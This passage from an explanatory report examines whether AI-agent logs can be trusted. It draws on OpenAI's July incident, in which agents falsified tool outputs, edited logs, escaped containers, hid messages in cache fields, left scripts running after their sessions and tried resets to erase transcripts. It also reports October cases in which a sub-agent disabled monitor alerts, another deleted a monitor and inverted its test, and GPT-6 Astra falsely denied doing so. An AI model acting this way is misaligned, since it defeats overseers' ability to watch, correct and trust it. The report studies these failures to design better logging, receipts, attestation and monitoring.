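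The true number is probably higher than 96, since the search for falsified calls missed some. The investigators think it missed them mostly because the falsification was complex and partly happened in the background, which made it hard to detect with the AI classifier used for the search. Gaps in the transcripts may have hidden other cases.

The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They consider it unlikely, partly because they should have seen intermediate attempts. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search for them thoroughly. The agents' method also limited what they could hide, because an agent had to prepare it with actions that appeared in its transcript and could not read the result of a hidden command without that result appearing there too.

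The lack of intermediate cases is good evidence about the agents' joint effort, since they usually shared advances with one another, but weaker evidence about a single agent that kept a discovery to itself. Wijk and colleagues do not rule out larger falsification, because an agent that did it well enough would have left no sign of it in the transcript.

### Where the recorder sits

The July agents also found log files inside their own containers and often changed what was already in them. These edits had no effect on the investigators' transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. Agents usually understood that these files were probably not the ones a scorer would use, and one wrote "Not source of truth" in its reasoning. Some edited the files anyway in case it helped.

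Recording outside the container therefore protected the transcripts from those edits. It did not keep out false outputs, because the recorder still relied on results from an environment the agents could influence.

In the case of the missing file, a harness outside the container would log "file created" whether or not the file existed, so the disk also has to be checked from outside the container. The host, the computer on which the container runs, could save a snapshot of the disk after each command that is supposed to write a file. If the 14:02 snapshot doesn't contain `customers.csv`, the entry is false. If that snapshot contains the file but a later one doesn't, something deleted it.

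The investigator then has to trust the host and the program that takes the snapshots. In July, some agents got out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one. They might have been able to reach a recorder in that virtual machine, even though it would have been outside the containers, so the snapshots would have to come from the physical machine.

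Checking how long each command took is an easier test. In the July case where an agent should have printed "REAL" and paused, the command returned at once. If logs included exact start and end times for every call, a program could flag commands that finished impossibly fast, such as a 40-gigabyte export in a tenth of a second. An agent could defeat this by adding a delay, so the test would catch only careless falsification.

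Some recent systems add a signed receipt to each tool call on the operator's side. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent carries out each call and signs a record of it with a key the model cannot access. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a separate process between the agent and its tools. Its receipts contain a hash of the output and note whether the tool ran and succeeded. The system cannot sign the model's own prose.

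Both designs would help if the agent never made the call and only told the user that it had created the file, because there would be no receipt. But if the agent made the call and the container returned a false "file created", the software could still sign that output, so the user has to trust both the signing software and the source of its information.

### Comparing records from different parties

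A second record of the same event can expose a false entry if the agent could not influence both. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they traced board messages back to the transcripts. In the final set, an analysis agent found the exact tool call for 93 of 100 sampled messages. For another six it found the likely agent but not the action, and it could not trace the last one.

This shows that the transcripts and the board mostly agreed, but the comparison started from messages that had reached the board, so it could not have detected a tool call that appeared to post a message that never arrived. An investigator looking for false entries would have to start with the posts recorded in the transcripts and look for each one on the board. Some would be missing for innocent reasons, such as being too long to post.

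Both sets of data also came from OpenAI. A more independent test would be to check Hugging Face's own logs for each request recorded in the transcripts.

Whether this remedy helps with the missing file depends on where the agent was supposed to put it. Creating a file on the container's own disk sends nothing across the network, so a firewall log would look the same whether or not the command worked. If the agent was supposed to upload the file to a storage service, the service should have a record of its arrival, and the network log should show an outgoing transfer of about the file's size at 14:02. If both records are missing, the harness entry is probably false. If the network log shows the transfer but the service has no record of it, the investigator should look at the service or at whatever the data passed through on the way there.

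The investigator has to trust that the service logs uploads correctly, that the clocks roughly agree, and that the agent didn't control the other records. A company can plan for this by having its agents deliver important files through a service that somebody else runs.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

A service's ordinary logs stay with the service, which may delete them or refuse to share them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service give the agent's owner a signed receipt instead. The owner is the person or business the agent acts for, not necessarily the company that runs it.

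In Figuera's Sello protocol, the agent presents an authorization token when it calls a service. The issuer signs the token, which contains the owner's public encryption key, so a compromised agent can't substitute another key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt containing the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and adds it to a public append-only log. The owner later retrieves the receipts and checks their signatures. Neither the agent nor the company running it ever holds the service's signing key.

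On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time. These figures exclude the time to send receipts to a public log, because the test used a simulated log on the same machine.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle than cost. Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He compared Sello with seven other schemes and found that none has the receiving service sign. That seems unfair to Signet, since he says its tool servers can sign their responses with their own keys. In most of the others, the agent or the company that operates it holds the signing key.

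A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services when an action should have involved all of them, but he doesn't claim that this is a guarantee. Someone who steals a service's key can forge receipts until the service revokes the key. They could also backdate the forgeries, so when Sello applies a revocation, it uses the time the public log added the receipt and ignores the time in the receipt itself.

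On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another on the message board, some of the July agents began signing their messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but not that either message was true. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

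If the export in the example went to a storage service, a receipt marked "success" would suggest that the file arrived and that somebody deleted it later. The hash in the receipt could also show whether a surviving copy was the file the agent had sent. But if the agent created the file with a command inside its own container, no independent service took part, so a receipt signed inside that container would be no more reliable than the output itself.

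### Attesting the recorder

An investigator may also doubt whether the company used the logging software it claims to have used. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an ordinary signed agent log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, whose honesty readers have to take on trust. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

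Hardware attestation aims to give a log some of that independence. One version uses a security chip called a trusted platform module, or TPM, and works in four steps:

1. As the computer starts, it sends the chip a hash of each piece of software it loads. The chip combines these into values that depend on the exact software and the order in which it loaded.
2. An outside checker sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
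3. The chip signs its stored values together with the random number and a hash of the log entry.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the values with those of the approved software.

Sokolov tried this with a program that imitates a TPM. The checker accepted the approved set-up and detected a change to the value that stood for the AI model. It also rejected an old answer sent in reply to a new random number, and a forged log entry attached to a genuine signature. The test shows that the steps work together, but it provides no evidence about the security of real hardware, and it used a placeholder hash in place of a model.

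A related approach runs the program in a trusted execution environment, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as a protected area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware can prove to someone elsewhere that the expected program is running there. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a system that covers the agent's code, its model and the software coordinating them, and adds measurements of the user's input and the final result.

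In the missing-file example, attestation of the recorder could show that an approved, unmodified program wrote "file created", but the entry would still be false if the container had given that program false output. Attestation would be more useful if it also covered the software that runs commands inside the container, because replacing that software could change the measured values. Measurements taken at start-up, however, won't reveal that someone later altered a program in memory. Keylime, a system that Sokolov mentions, repeats its checks while a machine runs, though it can only check what the machine measures.

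Sokolov acknowledges that attestation moves trust elsewhere. Instead of trusting only the agent's operator, an investigator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the checker and whoever decided which software is approved. Attested software may also behave in ways its owner did not expect. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

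### Checking which model wrote the text

The model name in a log can be misleading even if the provider is honest. Anthropic once had a bug that prevented its software from choosing the most likely tokens, and it went undetected for weeks. Some companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on rough measures of how the model called tools. A provider can also save money by quietly substituting a smaller model, or by quantizing the right one (storing its numbers less precisely).

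According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, most commercial models served over the internet don't offer hardware attestation, and running the model again on the recorded input can partly replace it. But re-runs often produce different text because of rounding, even when the original record is accurate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Token-DiFR, that allows for these small differences.

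Many serving programs choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

*zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so anyone with the seed can generate the same noise again. The checker needs the logged text, the seed, the settings and a trusted copy of the model. It feeds the whole text through the model once and calculates which token should have won at each position. It then measures how far the logged token fell short:

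*δ = z(expected token) − z(logged token)*

If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. Suppose the checker expects "saved", with a total of 21.4, but the log has "created", with 21.3. The gap of 0.1 could easily come from rounding. If the logged token had a total of 9, the gap of 12.4 would be much harder to explain. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs.

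In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the stated set-up. They then changed one thing at a time on three open-weight models, allowing for differences between GPU types.

| Change from the stated set-up | Tokens needed with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Result with Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Model stored in 4 bits per number instead of 16, or wrong seed | About 100 to 500 | Detected with a few thousand tokens |
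| Stored context reduced to 8 bits per number | About 1,000 to 5,000 | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

For the 4-bit change, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues calculated this score with false alarms limited to 1 percent. At that limit, a company that checked 10,000 honest samples could get about 100 false alarms, so an alarm justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a substitution. The method could detect the temperature change in the largest model when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider or gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

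Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, which only has to keep the seed and settings. Checking takes a single pass through the text, and models usually process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate it. But the checker also needs the model's weights. With a commercial model, that usually means the provider has to run the check, and outsiders have to trust the provider or an auditor it gives access to.

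Other methods require less from the provider but answer narrower questions or use much more resources. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model by repeatedly asking it trivial questions, such as for a random number between 1 and 100, and comparing the pattern of answers. This works without the weights, but it tests the current service, not the service as it was on the day of an incident.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal activity, which the provider has to save during the run. These fingerprints can reveal a 4-bit model from two tokens, but the researchers warn that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and obtain valid fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore show that the model processed the text but don't prove that the model wrote it.

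A cryptographic proof could show that the provider did the model's calculations correctly, without anyone having to repeat them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, so a 300-token message would take about nine days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the steps. It has handled a 70-billion-parameter model, but with only three samples, which would catch a single invalid step less than 2 percent of the time.

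For the missing file, Token-DiFR could help confirm that the stated model wrote the export command, provided the log contained enough of the model's text around it, since a single short command would be too little. The words "file created" came from the container, so the checker would treat them as model input and would not test whether they were true. If somebody had changed them after the run, the model's next few hundred tokens might fit the altered output badly enough for the check to flag them. But if the model had received the false output during the run, its response would fit that output and the check would pass.

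## Events that never reach the log

A log can contain only true entries and still leave out the event that matters. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and the harness logs every one, but call 150 starts a script that silently deletes 1,000 files. The log is complete for tool calls but has no entries for file deletions. A completeness figure is therefore meaningful only if someone states which kinds of events should have entries. An investigator can count the entries in the log but needs another source for the total number of events.

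Cryptography can't reveal an event that nobody submitted to the log. Suppose two runs are identical except that in the second, the agent also uploads a stolen file by an unrecorded route. The two logs are the same, byte for byte, and so are their hash chains and Merkle roots, so no check that uses only the log can tell the runs apart. An auditor with an earlier copy of the chain's head can detect that somebody dropped the final entries, but that doesn't help here because the upload was never in the chain.

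### How the July transcripts lost events

Wijk and colleagues found that most transcripts from the July attack were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some of it was lost when container resets erased recent actions from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages remained on the board.

The investigators estimated the loss from the resets whose length they could judge fairly confidently, and assumed the others were similar. This gave 7.5 percent of the agents' running time after they found the board. The investigators thought this was too high and settled on 3 to 4 percent of activity. OpenAI redacted their reasons, so outsiders can't check a correction that roughly halves the figure.

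The resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones around midnight on the night of 10 July, a few hours before an agent first read files from a Hugging Face server. Transcripts that lack 3 or 4 percent of activity overall could therefore lack much more from those hours.

Other transcripts stop too early. Three of the board messages that the investigators tried to trace appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that wrote them had ended. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many transcripts have this fault. The missing text matters more than its length suggests, because an agent submits its work at the end of its run. Wijk and colleagues think the missing endings are one reason their searches found less than they expected about what agents did when they submitted.

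The last of those three messages came from a background script that posted to the board whenever a file-archiving program ran. The transcript contains the tool call that started the script, but not the message the script sent hours later. Some agents built scripts to keep running after the agents had finished. One agent, URI23816B, left a "trip-wire" script that posted the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program after the agent had submitted its work. By then the agent was no longer making tool calls, so its transcript could not have included the post.

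A script can also run on someone else's computer. According to OpenAI, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. An agent's transcript could show it leaving a command in the dataset and later reading the results, but only records from Hugging Face's machines could show everything the command did there.

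The agents also communicated outside the main message board. They created directories in another part of Artifactory's cache, put messages in the "property" fields of cached files, and requested web pages with invented names so that the names would appear in the cache. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues thought the estimate fitted what they had seen but did not check it carefully. It excludes files that agents exchanged through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, which seemed to account for a small minority of the traffic.

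The investigators searched for other channels but missed the property fields. They found those in a separate search for agents trying to delete messages. There may be other channels that neither search found.

Some agents considered or attempted container resets, which could leave gaps in the log. One considered triggering a reset to remove the part of its transcript that showed the answer to its task. Others tried to trigger resets to get a new copy of the program they had to attack. One of these, agent 53927, announced its experiment on the board and never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the announcement. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deliberate reset by 13 July. They are fairly confident that there was none, because the agents had failed so often, but they acknowledge that a successful reset could have erased its own evidence.

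### The message-tracing estimate

To measure what the transcripts lacked, Wijk and colleagues relied on their test of 100 board messages, in which an analysis agent found the exact action for 93, only the likely agent for six and neither for one. They had drawn the messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding fragments of files. (The investigators' table of these results adds up to 101, because it has seven messages in the middle group where their text has six. The text's figures fit a sample of 100.)

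The best estimates are therefore that the transcripts contain the actions behind 93 percent of the messages, and that agents in the set wrote 99 percent of them. A different sample of 100 would probably have given slightly different results. A Wilson interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from the share in the sample:

*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the share found, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The simpler textbook formula works badly when the share is near 100 percent. If 99 out of 100 messages are found, it gives an upper limit of about 101 percent.

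| What the search found | Result | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | 93 of 100 | About 86 to 97 percent |
| At least the likely agent | 99 of 100 | About 95 to 99.8 percent |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is a reasonable description of a point estimate of 99 percent, but the true share could be below 95 percent, since the lower end of the interval is 94.6 percent before rounding. If the true share were exactly 95 percent, a sample of 100 would still produce 99 or more matches about 4 percent of the time.

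The sample only weakly supports the estimate for container resets. Two of the 100 messages came from periods that a reset had erased. The confidence interval for 2 in 100 is about 0.6 to 7 percent, which includes the investigators' estimate of 3 to 4 percent and is just below the 7.5 percent they rejected.

These intervals cover only sampling error. They don't account for mistakes by the analysis agent, which might have matched a message to the wrong action or missed the right one. It identified some likely authors by the names in their messages, and agents occasionally posted under the wrong name.

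The percentages are also calculated per message, so an agent that posted 500 times has 500 times the weight of one that posted once. Suppose 50 agents had each posted a single message and OpenAI had supplied none of their transcripts. A sample of 100 from the board's roughly 63,000 messages would have a 92 percent chance of including none of those 50.

An agent that never posted to the board can't appear in the sample. If it never looked at the board either, it would probably be missing from the transcripts too, because OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. Hundreds of agents could have worked alone or through another service without lowering the 99 percent figure. The message test could not have detected this, though there is no sign that it happened.

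The test also cannot measure actions that produced no message. If a reset erased an hour in which an agent ran 200 commands and posted nothing, no message on the board would reveal the gap. Wijk and colleagues apply their figure of a bit over 90 percent only to agents' activity on the message board, not to everything the agents did.

### Estimating what two logs both missed

When two systems record the same class of events, an investigator can estimate how many events neither recorded. Ecologists use the same calculation to count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the first log has *n₁* events, the second has *n₂*, and *m* events appear in both, the estimated total is:

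*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose a harness log contains 900 of an agent's outgoing requests and a network log contains 600, with 570 in both. The harness recorded 95 percent of the requests in the network log (570 of 600). If it recorded the same share of all requests, the agent made about 947 (900 / 0.95). The two logs together contain 930 different requests, so about 17 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that the harness is as likely to record a request that the network log missed as one that the network log caught. A fault that affects both logs breaks this assumption. Suppose the computer running both logs crashed and each lost the same 150 additional requests. The investigator would still count 900, 600 and 570 and estimate a total of 947, with no sign of the error in those counts. The true total would be nearly 1,100, and the harness log would contain about 82 percent of it.

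Two logs would have this problem if one container reset could erase both. Wijk and colleagues' test was less exposed to it because the board was on a separate server and kept its messages when a container was reset.

Matching errors push the estimate the other way. If the clocks disagree and the investigator fails to match 30 of the 570 shared requests, *m* falls to 540. The estimated total then rises to 1,000 and the harness's apparent coverage falls to 90 percent, even though the logs themselves haven't changed. Giving each request an identifier that both systems save would avoid most of these errors.

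### Ways to record more of what happens

One way to catch the traffic from background scripts is to send every outgoing request through a single recorded gateway. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that voluntary guidance issued by three US agencies on 16 October 2026 similarly recommends routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway.

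The July attack shows how this can fail. OpenAI had intended its containers to get software only through internal services such as Artifactory, but agents found ways to make Artifactory fetch other things for them. A gateway's log is complete only for traffic that has no other way out, and the gateway has to record where each request finally goes. A gateway can also be a bottleneck, as on 4 July, when Artifactory stopped working under the volume of the agents' requests. To record the contents of encrypted traffic, a gateway has to decrypt it, which puts passwords and private messages from every agent in one place.

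A network gateway can't record changes inside a container, such as the deletion of the 1,000 files. A sensor on the host computer could record each deletion, but it would also record every temporary file that an ordinary program creates, so the log would be much larger and harder to search.

Another method is the write-ahead entry, a record made before the action, like the one Sharif's draft requires in high-risk systems. The harness runs the command only after the storage system confirms the entry, so a crash leaves a logged call without a result and an investigator knows where to look. If each write takes five milliseconds, this adds only 50 seconds to 10,000 tool calls. When the command runs a script, the entry still records only the script's start.

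The company also has to decide whether the agent should keep running when the log's storage system fails. If it does, the log will have a gap. Stopping the agent avoids the gap but halts useful work, which gives people a reason to bypass the logging.

Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's disclosure, describes a related problem with a monitor on 3 October. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was turning staff feedback into test tasks when the monitor flagged something but could not save its reason to a database, so the work stopped. A researcher told the agent to change where the reasons were saved and try again. The agent passed the job to a sub-agent, and decided that an earlier instruction not to send messages also covered the monitor's alerts. The sub-agent then switched the alerts off. The monitor kept running and saved its reasons,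 so the record survived, but the researcher no longer received the alerts.

Sequence numbers can reveal entries that disappear between the harness and the log, but only if the harness assigns the numbers. If it numbers events before sending them to a log server, and the server receives 41, 42 and 44, event 43 is missing. If the server instead numbers events as they arrive, it labels the same three events 41, 42 and 43, and the log shows no gap.

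Events missing from the end leave no gap in either case, so a reader also needs to know how many events there should be. For some of the files they split into pieces on the board, the July agents put both the piece's number and the total number of pieces in each piece's name. Wijk and colleagues compared these totals with the number of pieces they had, and the two matched in the vast majority of cases.

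An unfinished log has no final event total, but regular heartbeat entries can also help reveal missing events. For example, the harness might write an entry every ten seconds with the number of its latest event, even if nothing new has happened. If the heartbeats stop, an investigator knows to within about ten seconds when the failure occurred. If they continue but the event with the latest number never arrives, that event was lost on its way to the log.

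After several waves of unexplained resets, one of the July agents, NEWSIG, set up a heartbeat script that posted regular updates to a directory on the board, so that other agents would know when its container reset. The updates stopped early on 12 July. The board was outside the container, so the reset could not erase the evidence of when it had happened. OpenAI could use the same method to mark where each transcript lost its recent history.

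A heartbeat shows only that the process sending it is running. The harness could keep sending heartbeats while a script it doesn't track copies files to another service. If 1,200 agents each send a heartbeat every ten seconds, they produce about 10 million entries a day, or 2 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. Storing that much is affordable, though a company might prefer a longer interval and accept knowing less precisely when a process stopped.

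Log entries copied to a separate system survive a reset. If OpenAI's harness had copied each transcript entry there immediately, a reset could have rolled back the agent's memory without erasing the record. Some of the agents protected their own notes this way by backing them up to the board. Full copies double the storage, and if another organization holds them, more people can read any private data they contain.

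### What OpenAI has committed to record

In its report on the July attack, OpenAI says it is setting a common standard in its research environments for monitoring accounts and permissions, network activity, and the systems that manage its computers. It is adding sensors on host computers to detect unusual activity, such as a program gaining more access than it should have. It is also limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations and checking them for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. These measures don't depend on the harness, so they could catch some of what background scripts do.

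OpenAI aims to monitor reasoning text and tool calls in every workload where a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The incident response part of the plan covers who must be told and who can stop a run, but it doesn't add any new records.

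OpenAI has committed to watching its agents more closely, but its plan sets no retention period for the records a monitor reads and includes no commitment to write-once storage or a copy outside the company. OpenAI could delete those records afterwards, so an investigator who arrived six months after an incident might find an alert without the transcript that caused it.

There is some outside evidence about how much OpenAI monitored before the expansion. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe spending three weeks at the company from 21 July, with access to its internal code and interviews with about a dozen staff, partly to estimate what share of its agents' activity the monitors covered. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimate as roughly 75 to 94 percent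 of internal agent traffic. An agent that no monitor covered may still have left a transcript, so the estimate does not measure how complete OpenAI's logs were. The width of the range does suggest that even people with access to the code could not determine the coverage precisely.

OpenAI has since extended the system, which it described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system now covers all internal use of Codex, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers "most workloads", which leaves a gap of unknown size. OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the July incident and says it could have alerted staff more than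 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

An agent can also remove the monitoring while it works. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was moving code when its sub-agent deleted the connection to the monitor. The sub-agent also rewrote a test that checked that the monitor was present so that it checked that the monitor was absent. When asked whether the monitoring was still there, Astra replied that it had not removed any active monitor, a statement OpenAI calls false. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI discovered this case and the 3 October case on the days they happened. OpenAI also found several earlier deployments that had started with monitoring switched off.

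OpenAI has not concluded that the agents meant to escape oversight. It has changed its automatic reviewer to stop actions that would disable a monitor, and is building a system to end any job that lacks required monitoring. That system will need a list of running jobs from a source other than the monitors, because a job that started without a monitor won't appear in their records.
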